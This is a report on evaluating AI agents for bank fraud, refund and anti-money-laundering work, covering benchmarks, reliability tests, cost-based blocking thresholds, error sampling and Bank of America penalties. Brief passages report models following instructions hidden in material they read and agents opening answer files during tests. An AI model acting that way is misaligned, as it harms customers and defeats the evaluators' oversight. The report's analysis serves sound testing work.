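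Newer models score higher. ZenML's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Real-World Knowledge Retrieval and Tool Use* (2026), a summary of Sierra's work, reports that GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% by May 2026, consistent with Sierra's own estimate that about 63 percentage points remained to be gained. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of a later version, ranks Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. According to EvalScope, a toolkit for running such tests, the later version includes more than 75 corrections to tasks in banking and other fields, which may account for some of the rise.

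Artificial Analysis gives no pass^k for these banking scores, so a bank can't tell from them how consistently an agent solves the same tasks. A single-attempt score of 51.3% could mean a pass^4 of about 7% if all the tasks are equally hard, or about 51% if the agent solves the same half of the tasks every time.

Testing whether a model is right every time, and not just on a single attempt, can change which model a firm should choose. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, a separate test of data analysis, runs each of 80 tasks five times and counts a task only if all five answers are correct. GPT-6.2 Astra leads by this measure with 62.5%. Inkling 2 Small has the highest score on a single attempt, 71.3%, but is not among the top three when all five answers must be correct.

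These tasks all involve customer service or office analysis, so the scores apply only loosely to fraud and post-trade agents. Hudson (2026) warns more generally in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* that a model at the top of a public ranking may do worse on compliance questions that depend on documents.

### Repetition, broken tools and reworded requests

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used 165 general office and research tasks and 26 tasks at a simulated airline service desk, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. The twelve measures they developed would suit a bank, although none was involved in the study.

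The researchers ran every task five times under identical conditions. They scored the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Four successes in five give 0.36, and an even split would give 0. An agent that always fails gets the maximum score of 1, so the score means little without the success rate. They also compared the order of the agent's actions and the computing resources it used across runs, both of which matter to an auditor reconstructing a decision.

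The researchers then tested how well the agents coped with disturbances. They made tools and logins fail with a probability of 20%, changed the names and formats of data fields, and reworded each request in five ways. The score for each disturbance is the success rate under it divided by the normal success rate. Most agents coped well with failing tools. Rewording lowered success rates more. For example, an agent that understands "cancel my subscription" may fail on "end my plan". The worst affected agent lost about a quarter of its successes when requests were reworded, according to the scores in Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

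After each task, the agents rated their own confidence. Newer models' ratings matched their overall success rates fairly well, but did not reliably separate successes from failures. The tracker's scores imply that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than a randomly chosen failure between 54% and 75% of the time, depending on the agent. Random guessing would give 50%. A firm that sends only the "unsure" cases to its staff will therefore miss many errors.

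To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model look for broken rules, such as a missing identity check, and weighted each violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. They left it out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. A serious error of £5,000 gets the same weight as one of £5 million, so a bank could use the same formula with pounds in place of the three weights. The newest models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation across all models.

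The 15 agents' success rates in the tracker range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The agent with the highest success rate came third for reliability. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to solve a task.

### What studies of fraud agents leave unmeasured

Published research on language models in fraud work rarely goes as far as the Princeton tests. In *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, Gabani (2026) started from the reference lists of three earlier surveys and followed citations during April and May 2026. He left out about a dozen papers whose "language model" was an older kind of text classifier, and several that used a model only to label data. That left 49 sources: 18 on fraud and investigations, 14 on moderating online content,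 and 17 on wider concerns such as attacks and misleading explanations. Some are research systems, benchmarks or surveys, so fewer than 49 describe live deployments.

Most of the 18 fraud sources report accuracy on stored data. None gives a clear time per decision, a dollar cost per decision, or a test of calibration. Three include some evidence about human reviewers or users. One of the most detailed studies covers the FAA Framework, an agent that investigated 500 credit-card cases in about seven steps each. Its developers measured the evidence it found, the logic of its conclusions and the amount of text it processed. They did not publish results on its speed, cost or behaviour under attack.

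These gaps matter because a bank has only seconds to stop an instant payment, and it can't rely on a blocking threshold if nobody has checked the scores' calibration. Gabani concludes that the evidence favours leaving routine decisions to faster conventional models and using language models for harder cases and investigations. The evidence does not establish whether a language model could replace a real-time fraud system.

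The review is limited because Gabani coded all the sources alone and searched specifically for moderation systems in live use, but not for the speed and cost of fraud systems. Banks also have good reason to keep such details from fraudsters, so some may have measured speed and cost without publishing the results. A later check, not included in the review's counts, found a payment-dispute system with a published time limit of 20 seconds, which suggests that firms can disclose at least a time limit.

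Attacks need separate tests because fraudsters deliberately search for cases where an agent fails. Gabani cites a public competition in which all 13 leading models sometimes followed instructions hidden in the material they read, at rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### From old cases to live money

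The firm can order the refund agent's tests so that money is at risk only near the end. It should write down the pass mark for each stage before anyone has a result to defend.

Testing starts with replaying past cases. The agent receives old refund requests, and the firm compares its decisions with those on file. This is quick, and a large firm may well have 30,000 such cases. But the clerks who decided them made mistakes too. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaves out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because of faults such as answer keys that cancelled flights against the airline's own policy. Someone should therefore examine each disagreement before counting it against the agent.

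The old file may also reveal the answer, for instance in a later note that the firm reversed the refund. The Princeton team found that its agents could open a file containing the correct answers or look them up on public websites. Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* reports an earlier case in which the researchers withdrew an agent's results because its demonstration file contained examples from the test. A replay also fails as soon as the agent asks for something the clerk did not, because the past customer cannot answer a new question.

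In a simulated system, a simulated customer can reply to the agent and the tester can introduce faults. For example, the tester can make the payment service accept a refund but lose the confirmation. An agent that simply tries again will pay the refund twice. The tester should inspect every step as well as the final balance, because an agent might open the wrong customer's account before issuing the correct refund, and a comparison of final records would miss this. Simulation covers only the faults that someone has thought of, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers don't use the ambiguous and ungrammatical language that real customers do.

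In shadow running, the agent decides live cases but its decisions are not carried out, only compared with those of the staff. At 2,000 refunds a day, a test on 30,000 cases takes 15 days. It covers the real mix of cases, including scams that appeared after the old files closed. However, because the agent's decisions take no effect, the test cannot show which refusals customers would complain about or how fraudsters would adapt. The agent and the staff can also agree and both be wrong. A test run during a quiet fortnight in February will not show how the agent handles the returns after Christmas.

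In limited live use, the agent makes real refunds of, say, up to £20 each and £500 a day, and staff check all of them. This is the first stage at which its retries, duplicates and refusals have real effects. The low limit keeps losses small but also excludes large and unusual refunds, so the firm should raise it in steps and keep checking the newly permitted amounts. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before a pilot becomes a live service. They note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works on its own.

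Any change of model, prompt or tool produces a different agent, and the 30,000 clean trials are evidence only about the old one. Switching to a new model, such as Qwen3 in Mastercard's test, is one risk, but Princeton's rewording results suggest that even a small edit to a prompt can matter. After each change, the firm needs to test the agent on a fixed set of cases and then run it in shadow for a short period. It should hide some of these cases from the developers, who could otherwise keep adjusting the prompt until the agent passes the cases they know.

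Fraudsters can also change their methods, so the firm should repeat the tests at regular intervals even when it has changed nothing. Only one of Gabani's 18 fraud sources dealt directly with this kind of drift.

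## Choosing when a fraud agent blocks a payment

Testing shows how often a fraud agent is wrong. The bank still has to decide how likely fraud must be before the agent blocks a payment. That threshold depends on the costs of blocking a legitimate payment and of letting a fraudulent one through.

### The blocking threshold

Suppose a payment has probability p of being fraudulent. If the bank releases a fraudulent payment, the loss is L. If it blocks a legitimate one, the cost is c, which includes the customer's trouble, the phone calls and the chance that the customer leaves. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing the payment then costs pL on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)c. Blocking is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

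p > c / (L + c)

If L is £500 and c is £10, the threshold is 10/510, or about 2%. The bank should therefore block a payment that has a 3% chance of being fraudulent. For 100 such payments, blocking them all inconveniences 97 honest customers at a cost of £970, while releasing them all loses £1,500 to fraud.

Wrongly freezing the account that receives a customer's salary does much more harm than wrongly holding a transfer, because she may miss her rent and spend days sorting out the problem. If c is £400 and the freeze would prevent the same £500 loss, the threshold rises to 400/900, or 44%. A 3% chance of fraud is enough to justify holding the transfer but far too low to justify the freeze, so an agent that can do both needs a threshold for each.

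*ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a study of financial risk in business software, uses the same formula. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) instead counts an administrative cost for every block, right or wrong. In its example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. The bank should block it, because releasing it costs €100 on average and blocking it costs €10. The threshold is then c/L. The two formulas nearly agree when c is small relative to L, but for the frozen salary account c/L gives 80% instead of 44%. A bank therefore has to separate the costs of every block, such as an analyst's time, from the costs that only wrong blocks cause.

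The threshold also depends on the payment amount. With c fixed at £10, the threshold is about 17% for a £50 payment, 2% for £500 and 0.2% for £5,000. A single cut-off for all payments therefore blocks too many small ones and too few large ones. Plotted against the amount, the threshold is a hyperbola, which *FraudFox* (2026) derives for deciding whether to pass or investigate an order.

But c, the cost of a wrong block, may also grow with the amount. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of Brazil's instant payment system Pix, assumes that a wrong block costs 50 reais plus 2% of the payment. The threshold then never falls below about 2%, however large the payment.

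The bank should hold the £900 transfer to the supposed builder if a wrong hold costs £10, because the transfer scored 0.08 and the threshold is then 0.011. A threshold of 0.10, which would release the payment, makes sense only if a wrong hold costs at least £100. The bank should subtract any money it expects to recover from L. If it counts only its own losses, L also depends on who must reimburse the customer for a missed scam. A possible penalty for a badly set system complicates both costs.

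### Why most alarms are false

Because fraud is rare, most of the payments that even a good detector flags are legitimate. Suppose a bank handles one million payments, of which 500 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 80% of the fraudulent payments and flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones. That produces 400 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 7% of alarms are right.

Overall accuracy hides this. The detector decides 99.5% of payments correctly, but a system that approved everything would score 99.95%.

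A fraud detector can still be worth having when 93% of its alarms are false. If it catches 400 frauds of £500 each and raises 5,000 false alarms that cost £10 each, it prevents £200,000 in losses at a cost of £50,000. It breaks even when a false alarm costs £40. If every alarm froze a salary account at a cost of £400, the false alarms would cost £2 million.

Real fraud rates can be even lower. Zeimarani and colleagues report that Brazilian banks accept fraud claims on 0.0056% of Pix transactions, or 56 in a million. At that rate, the same detector would catch 45 frauds per million transactions and raise 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be right. The true rate is probably higher because this figure excludes unreported fraud.

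### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula works only if p is a real probability. Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 that ranks payments usefully but is far from the actual frequency of fraud among payments with that score.

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) trained a classifier on PaySim, a public set of 6.4 million synthetic mobile-money transactions. Only 0.13% were fraudulent, so he gave each fraud the weight of several hundred legitimate payments so that the rare frauds would still affect the training. In the test data, 103,165 payments received scores between 0.2 and 0.8. If these scores were probabilities, more than 20,000 of the payments would have been fraudulent, but only 184 (0.18%) were. A bank that read the scores as probabilities and blocked payments above a 2% threshold would have blocked all 103,165.

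Engineers can correct this by calibrating the scores to match the observed frequency of fraud. *ERP-RiskBench* uses Platt scaling, which fits a curve from raw scores to observed outcomes, and checks the result by plotting predicted frequencies against actual ones. The calibration data must contain the normal mix of payments, or the corrected scores will be wrong too.

Calibration also goes out of date as customers and fraudsters change their habits. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) recommends tracking the stability of the scores and the expected loss over a moving period, and adjusting the thresholds accordingly. A bank should be especially careful with a language model that rates risk as "high" or as 4 out of 5, because the bank has no p to compare with the threshold until it has measured what share of payments with that rating are fraudulent.

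### Asking, delaying and reviewing

Besides blocking or releasing a payment, the bank can ask the customer about it. The same risk-cost paper gives a formula for the expected cost of this option. Put simply, it multiplies the chance that the answer misleads the bank by the sum of the expected costs of releasing and blocking, then adds the cost of asking.

Suppose a question costs £1 and leads to the right decision 90% of the time. With L at £500 and c at £10, the three options cost the following on average.

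| Probability of fraud | Release | Block | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £0.50 | £9.99 | £2.05 |
| 5% | £25.00 | £9.50 | £4.45 |
| 60% | £300.00 | £4.00 | £31.40 |

Asking is cheapest between about 0.4% and 14%. Below that range the bank should release the payment, and above it the bank should block.

If the answers are right only half the time, asking costs £1 more than the average of the other two options, so one of them is always cheaper. This matters for scams because a thief with a stolen phone may fail a security question, but a scam victim answers honestly that she wants to pay the builder, and the scammer may have told her what to say. The formula uses one success rate for everybody, so a bank should measure the rate separately for victims and for customers who are not being defrauded.

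Delaying a payment helps only if someone at the bank uses the time to ask questions or investigate. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious outgoing Pix payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. Zeimarani and colleagues simulated these holds with ordinary fraud scores and human analysts, but no AI agents. In their simulation, any payment still waiting when the hold ends goes through. With one fixed rule for raising alerts, 52% of alerts expired this way. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match when alerts arrived reduced this to 2%.

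Review capacity also affects which rule is best. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alert, the 5,400 alerts in the example above take 900 hours. In the simulation, a rule that blocked payments above a fixed score did better than one that took account of the queue when the review team was at full size, but it lost that advantage when the team was halved. The simulation reproduced Brazil's recovery rate for 2025 but not for early 2026, so its figures are better for comparing rules than for predicting losses.

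### SR-Fraud: one model call per payment

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for payments at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In the intended setup, an ordinary classifier and fixed rules screen every payment, and a language model judges only the risky or unclear ones.

For each of these, a program collects the payment's details, up to 15 of the user's most recent transactions, and a summary of how quickly they arrived. The model reads all this once and replies with a risk level from 1 to 5, without explanation. The system blocks the payment at 4 or 5. If the system cannot read the reply, it lets the payment through. This avoids needless blocks, but a model that fails this way stops no fraud.

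A short list of rules can then change only borderline decisions, by blocking a payment rated 3 or releasing one rated 4.

A second agent helps write these rules once a week, away from live payments. It studies earlier mistakes whose outcomes are now known, usually because a customer has disputed a charge, and suggests amounts and other details that might identify similar cases. A fixed program combines the suggestions into candidate rules and tests them against known outcomes. It accepts a new blocking rule only if a cautious estimate of the rule's precision (the share of its blocks that are correct) exceeds the model's own precision by a set margin, and it accepts at most five of these rules a week. In the main test, the program made 9,789 checks, accepted eight rules and retired two.

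Deciding when to release a payment is harder because the bank never learns whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent. The program therefore uses payments rated 3 that went through as a stand-in for those rated 4.

The researchers replayed nine weeks of past payments, of which 813 out of 16,140 were fraudulent. They compared the system with CatBoost, a common method that builds a classifier from decision trees. The table shows differences in percentage points from a CatBoost classifier trained only once. Recall is the share of frauds caught. The language model is Claude Sonnet 4.6.

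| System | Precision | Recall | Recall by value | Payments blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, retrained monthly | +4.2 | +4.1 | +3.9 | 5.00% |
| Language model, current payment only | −8.0 | −21.6 | −35.7 | 2.16% |
| Language model with recent history | −0.9 | +5.0 | −7.6 | 5.97% |
| Full SR-Fraud | +4.5 | +12.3 | +11.7 | 6.08% |

Tan and colleagues publish only differences, but combining these with the numbers of blocked payments implies that SR-Fraud caught roughly 44% of the frauds and that about 37% of the payments it blocked were fraudulent. The sample left out many legitimate payments, so the 37% figure would be lower with the normal mix of payments.

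SR-Fraud also blocked more payments than CatBoost, and blocking more payments makes it easier to catch fraud. When the researchers let each system block exactly 982 payments, SR-Fraud's recall was still 8.2 points higher than that of the classifier trained once. Its lead over the retrained classifier shrank to 3.7 points, and none of the differences between SR-Fraud and the retrained classifier was statistically significant. A bank that already retrains its classifier every month therefore has only weak evidence that SR-Fraud would catch more fraud overall.

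The system did stand out during a sudden attack of 206 small, coordinated frauds in the eighth week. When each method blocked the same number of payments, SR-Fraud's recall on these frauds was 34.5 points higher than the unchanged classifier's, while retraining gained 10.2 points. The weekly rules could not have reflected this attack, because its outcomes were not yet known. The language model recognised it from the users' recent transactions.

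The model needs the right person's transaction history. For users with at least three earlier transactions, it blocked 4.5% of payments when given their real history and 60.6% when the researchers substituted someone else's. A fault that mixed up customer records could therefore make the system block most payments.

The fixed program that tests the rules was also useful. In a comparison system, the model wrote its weekly lessons as free text and applied them without such a check. That system then blocked 15% to 41% of payments, depending on the model used.

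Half of SR-Fraud's model calls finished within 1.31 seconds, and 95% within 2.41 seconds. CatBoost took less than a tenth of a second. A version that reasoned step by step before answering took a median of 47 seconds, which is too slow for a card purchase but would fit easily into a half-hour hold. At about 1.8 cents per call to Sonnet 4.6, checking a million payments would cost about $18,000, while checking only the 5,400 that the example detector flagged would cost about $100.

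SR-Fraud gives the time and cost per decision, which Gabani found missing from earlier fraud studies. It still has no calibrated probabilities, and the test did not affect any live payments. Without the weekly rules, replacing Sonnet 4.6 with the newer Sonnet 5 lowered recall by 22 points, so a routine model upgrade could undo all the gains.

### An agent that investigates the unclear cases

SR-Fraud's language model does no planning while a payment is pending. Sharma tested an agent that does investigate cases, built on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model released in late 2024. The agent received 60 cases that a classifier had scored between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent. It could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and the main reasons for it, the accounts' links to other accounts, and similar past cases. After at most eight rounds, it had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate"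 and give its reasons. The system stored every step so a reviewer could reconstruct the decision.

The agent was right in 39 cases, while treating every score of 0.5 or more as fraud was right in 43. The agent disagreed with this rule eight times, and in six of those it replaced a correct decision with an error. Eight disagreements are too few to show that the agent is worse, but they are no evidence that it improves on the classifier.

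In all eight disagreements, the classifier indicated fraud, but the agent cleared the payment because it resembled a legitimate past case more closely than a fraudulent one. One of these payments went to a recipient with nine different senders, and the classifier gave it a score of 0.677. The agent called this score its strongest evidence but still cleared the payment, which was fraudulent.

The agent's written reasons were coherent even when its decision was wrong, so an analyst could easily have accepted them. The agent never chose "escalate", so a bank that wants unclear cases to reach a person needs a rule outside the agent. Sharma tried sending a case to a person when the agent contradicted a classifier score of at least 0.65 or at most 0.35. This rule flagged two errors and no correct decisions, but he devised it after seeing the 60 cases he tested it on.

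### Agents that build the classifier

A bank can also use agents to build the detector and then leave them out of the payment decision. *SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents in sequence. The first describes the data, the second chooses a type of classifier and writes the code to train it, and the third revises that code for up to 20 rounds. They produce a conventional classifier, so no language model slows down the payment.

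Chen and colleagues compared SAGE with five alternatives on five fraud datasets, one of them from a telecommunications company. SAGE did better on most measures in 24 of the 25 comparisons. Its lead over three human data scientists was not statistically significant, so its main benefit may be saving them time.

SAGE's near-perfect result on PaySim calls for caution because it may depend on the senders' balances in that data. Sharma found that these balances almost reveal which payments are fraudulent, since they add up exactly for 99% of frauds but only 21% of legitimate payments. A classifier that used the balances scored 0.998 out of 1 for ranking frauds above other payments, and 0.77 without them.

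Results at a very low false-alarm rate are more useful to a bank. When SAGE's classifiers were limited to flagging one good payment in 10,000, they caught 38% of the frauds in a set of online purchases and 79% in a set of European card payments. The human specialists' classifiers caught almost exactly the same shares.

A detector with the 38% figure would catch 190 frauds in the earlier million payments and raise 100 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If each fraud caught saves £500 and each false alarm costs £10, this detector would save £94,000 overall, while the detector whose alarms are correct only 7% of the time would save £150,000. If each false alarm costs £400 instead, the first detector would save £55,000 and the second would lose £1.8 million.

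SAGE chooses a classifier with a fixed formula that rewards several measures of accuracy and penalises low recall, but leaves out these sums. In one run it rejected a revised classifier with a better balance of precision and recall because the revision caught 72% of frauds, below the 75% minimum that the first agent had set. A bank should set that minimum itself, from its own values of L and c.

### Fraud in payments made by agents

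When a customer's AI agent makes the payment, a fraud detector has to judge software as well as people. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested how well existing checks find fraud in such payments. Both work at Gordon AI, which makes the main detection software in the test.

The researchers generated artificial payment sessions using prices from 1,647 real services and patterns from 1,068 settlements, then added 20 types of fraud. Some types break a fixed rule, some become visible only over several payments, some involve a genuine seller who takes too much, and some begin with a misled or misbehaving agent. They set the detector's thresholds using only sessions without fraud, aiming to send no more than 10% of those sessions to review.

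On new data, the detector flagged 6.5% of clean sessions and blocked 0.9%. It caught at least 89% of the cases in five types of fraud, but did no better than chance on eight others. Four of those eight involved a genuine seller, so an identity check could not expose them. The researchers had included one of these four as a control that their design could not detect. Each type had about 30 cases, so the rate for a single type could be off by 19 percentage points.

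On the four types that begin with the agent, a language model used as the judge caught only 26% of cases on average and wrongly flagged 13.3% of legitimate ones. A set of fixed text patterns caught 20%. It raised no false alarms on 80 legitimate examples written by a separate model, but by the rule of three its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%.

Srivastava and Paul also varied the share of clean sessions that the main detector could send to review. It caught 26% of all fraud cases with a limit of 1%, 44% with 5% or 10%, and 69% with 20%. Because fraud is rare in practice, many flags would be false. If one session in 1,000 were fraudulent, a detector that caught 44% of fraudulent sessions and flagged 6.5% of clean ones would be correct in about one of every 150 flags.

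## Finding wrong fraud decisions after launch

Once a fraud agent is live, its decisions limit what the bank can learn about its errors. If the agent blocks a £900 transfer to a builder, the bank can't see whether the customer would later have reported the payment as fraud. If the agent releases a payment to a scammer, the bank finds out only when the victim notices and complains.

This can badly distort a bank's statistics. Suppose the bank uses the detector that flagged 5,400 of a million payments, and blocks all of them. It stops 400 frauds and 5,000 legitimate payments, and lets 100 frauds through, of which victims report 70. A manager who counts every block as a prevented fraud would calculate a catch rate of 98.7% (5,400 of 5,470), when the true rate is 80% (400 of 500).

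Retraining on these records can make the errors permanent. If engineers label every blocked payment as fraud, the new classifier learns to block the same honest customers. If they leave the blocked payments out, the new classifier learns nothing about the kinds of payment the old one always blocked.

Money laundering is harder to measure than payment fraud because there is usually no victim to call the bank. A US bank must file a suspicious activity report with the authorities on possibly criminal transactions. If it doesn't, the launderer has no reason to complain, and the bank discovers the omission only if its staff look for it or someone outside asks about the customer. Unnecessary reports stay hidden too, because US law forbids the bank to tell customers about them.

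### Sampling below the threshold

To find missed fraud, the bank can have people investigate a random sample of the cases the system did not flag. Banks call this below-the-line testing, where the line is the score at which the system stops a payment or opens an investigation.

Suppose a monitoring system adds up the points on each customer's alerts and opens an investigation at 20. In one month, 100,000 customers have alerts that total less than 20 points. The bank divides them into three bands by score and draws 200 customers at random from each. Investigators review all 600 as if the system had opened an investigation, and decide which ones the bank should have reported. For each band, the bank multiplies the share who should have been reported by the number of customers in the band to estimate how many it missed.

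| Score | Customers | Sampled | Reportable cases found | Estimated missed cases | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 4,000 | 200 | 80 | 1,600 | 1,300 to 1,900 |
| 10–14 | 16,000 | 200 | 10 | 800 | 400 to 1,400 |
| 1–9 | 80,000 | 200 | 1 | 400 | 10 to 2,200 |

The estimates add up to 2,800 missed cases. If the bank filed 4,200 reports that month on cases above the line, it caught about 4,200 of 7,000, or 60%.

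The top band has by far the highest rate of missed cases, so the threshold is too high. But most of the uncertainty comes from the bottom band, where one case in the sample represents 400. If the bank can carry out another 600 investigations and wants a more precise estimate of the total, it should take about 310 from the bottom band, 190 from the middle and 100 from the top. This split makes each band's sample proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the number of customers in the band and p is the share of reportable cases.

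The investigators can be wrong too. If they call one innocent customer in 200 suspicious, they will report about one suspicious case in the bottom band even if it contains none. A second investigator should therefore check any case they report there. The bank should also mix the sample with cases from above the line and hide the scores, since an investigator who knows that a case scored 3 will probably expect it to be innocent.

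This sample includes only customers with at least one alert. If no rule covers a certain kind of deposit, deposits of that kind have no score and can't appear in any band. The bank needs another sample, drawn from all transactions, to find such gaps.

### Releasing a few blocked payments

None of this shows how many of the blocked payments were legitimate. One way to find out is to release a few of them at random and wait to see whether they turn out to be fraudulent.

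Suppose a fraud agent blocks 2,000 payments a month that average £60 and score only just above the blocking threshold. Software picks 100 of them at random and releases them. After several months, when most customers who will dispute a payment have done so, six of the 100 have turned out to be fraudulent. This suggests about 120 of the 2,000 were fraudulent and 1,880 were legitimate.

Under the threshold formula, if a wrong block costs £10, the bank should block a £60 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 10/70, or 14%. The estimated share of fraud from the sample is 6%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 13%. If victims report only 70% of frauds, the estimate rises to about 9%, still below the threshold. The bank has probably been blocking payments that it should release. At 6%, releasing all 2,000 would cost £7,200 a month in fraud and save £18,800 in wrong blocks. The experiment cost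 £360 in fraud, which the bank should refund to the victims.

The blocked payments to release have to be chosen at random. If analysts choose them, they will pick the ones that look honest, and the result will show mainly that analysts can spot some honest payments. SR-Fraud instead uses slightly lower-rated payments that went through as a substitute for blocked ones, which costs nothing but works only if the two groups are alike.

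A bank should never release a customer's life savings or a transfer to someone under sanctions just to measure errors. For payments like these, it can instead fully investigate a random sample of the blocks, for instance by asking the customer for a builder's invoice. This takes more staff time and leaves some cases unresolved, but no money goes to a fraudster. It also suits account freezes, because the bank can quickly unfreeze any sampled account that turns out to belong to an honest customer.

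### Complaints and customer groups

An upheld complaint is a confirmed false positive, and the bank can count it at almost no extra cost. But the count misses many others, because many wrongly flagged customers give up or never learn how to complain.

Suppose a bank freezes 6,000 accounts in three months and upholds complaints about 540 of them, or 9%. It then investigates a random sample of 300 frozen accounts and finds that 90, or 30%, belong to honest customers. About 1,800 of the 6,000 freezes were therefore wrong, and fewer than a third of those led to a successful complaint. Until the next sample, the bank can roughly estimate its wrong freezes by multiplying upheld complaints by 3.3.

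That multiplier fails if complaining becomes harder. A drop in upheld complaints may mean the agent has improved, or that callers now wait two hours and hang up. The bank should track abandoned calls and undecided complaints as well as upheld ones.

A low overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group of customers. Suppose a bank wrongly freezes the accounts of 500 of its 100,000 honest customers, or 0.5%. If 300 of them are among the 5,000 who receive state benefits, the rate for that group is 6%, against about 0.2% for everyone else. The difference matters more because people on benefits are likely to have less money elsewhere to live on while the bank corrects its mistake.

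The bank should compare the share of honest customers whose accounts it freezes in each group, which requires a random sample from each. Comparing the total number of freezes would be misleading, because fraudsters may target one group more than another. The bank should also look into groups with very few alerts, in case someone has switched off a rule for them.

### Bank of America's frozen benefit cards

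Bank of America has made both kinds of error on a large scale, and neither case involved an AI agent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the bank handled prepaid cards for unemployment benefits, and its automated fraud filters froze accounts and denied people money that was theirs.

Bank of America faced joint action in July 2022 from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects customers of financial firms, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Visbanking's *CFPB and OCC Fine BoA $225 Million* reports that the bank had to give customers the money its filters had wrongly denied them and compensate each of them for the financial harm they suffered while their accounts were frozen. Customers could seek more through a formal review. The CFPB's penalty was $100 million. The OCC's is less certain, because the article gives it as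 $150 million but the $225 million total in its headline implies $125 million.

When a bank sets its threshold for freezing money, it should include compensation for harm in the cost of a wrong freeze. Returning a frozen $600 does not cover the late fee on the customer's rent or the interest on a loan they took out in the meantime.

*BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reports that the OCC ended its order against Bank of America in June 2026. This does not prove that the bank had fixed everything. According to Traders Union's *OCC issues June enforcement actions, ends Bank of America order*, the OCC ends orders when a bank has complied, but also when a provision is out of date or a new action covers the unresolved points.

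### Bank of America's missed reports

In October 2026 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on the same bank for the opposite error, failing to notice and report suspicious activity. FinCEN is the part of the US Treasury that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. The bank admits the facts and violations set out in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). The order lists a bank's basic duties under the law, which include independent testing of its controls and continuous monitoring to find and report suspicious transactions.

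The bank's monitoring system, Event Processor, worked much like the one in the sampling example. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026), a legal summary of the order, explains that the system gave points to alerts, grouped them by customer and opened a case only when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. The bank had originally set the 20-point threshold by judgement. Some high-risk factors earned only one point each, so a customer with no other alerts could trigger 19 of them in a year without the system opening a case.

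The bank tested groups that scored just under the 20-point threshold and found that between 38% and 45% warranted a suspicious activity report. At a rate of 38%, a random sample of only ten groups has a 99% chance of containing at least one reportable case. The bank kept the threshold at 20 until December 2023, even though its own validation reports had repeatedly identified these missed cases and the badly set weights.

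The bank's management concentrated on the workload. In 2021 a recalibration lowered the risk weights overall, and the bank described it in terms of "case load reduction" and a "permissible" loss of reports. In 2023 the head of financial crimes had a senior manager repeat a test that had exposed gaps in the controls. The conclusion of the second test was that the system was "working as intended".

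When the bank finally lowered the threshold, it reviewed past activity and found that it had failed to file nearly 8,900 reports, covering almost $4 billion. It expected the new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month and to require 750 more staff, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). That is about 21 investigations a month for each new employee, or one each working day. Legal 500 reports that FinCEN found the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs.

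For most of the period, Bank of America had no objective limit on the share of missed cases (false negatives) it would accept. A bank could decide in advance, for example, that no more than 5% of the cases just below its threshold may deserve a report. That would allow ten in a sample of 200, whereas Bank of America's rates would have produced between 76 and 90. A bank should also write down who must lower the threshold when a sample exceeds the limit, and how soon, so that nobody can order another test instead.

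Lowering the threshold also fails if nobody has time to read the new cases. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, report that the OCC found a backlog of 200,000 alerts with no investigator assigned in 2024. They say the OCC also found that from 2019 to 2023, between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity the system captured was never investigated. The *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), also published by their law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, describes these percentages as potentially suspicious activity on which the bank filed no report. These measures differ because an investigator can review a case and rightly decide not to report it.

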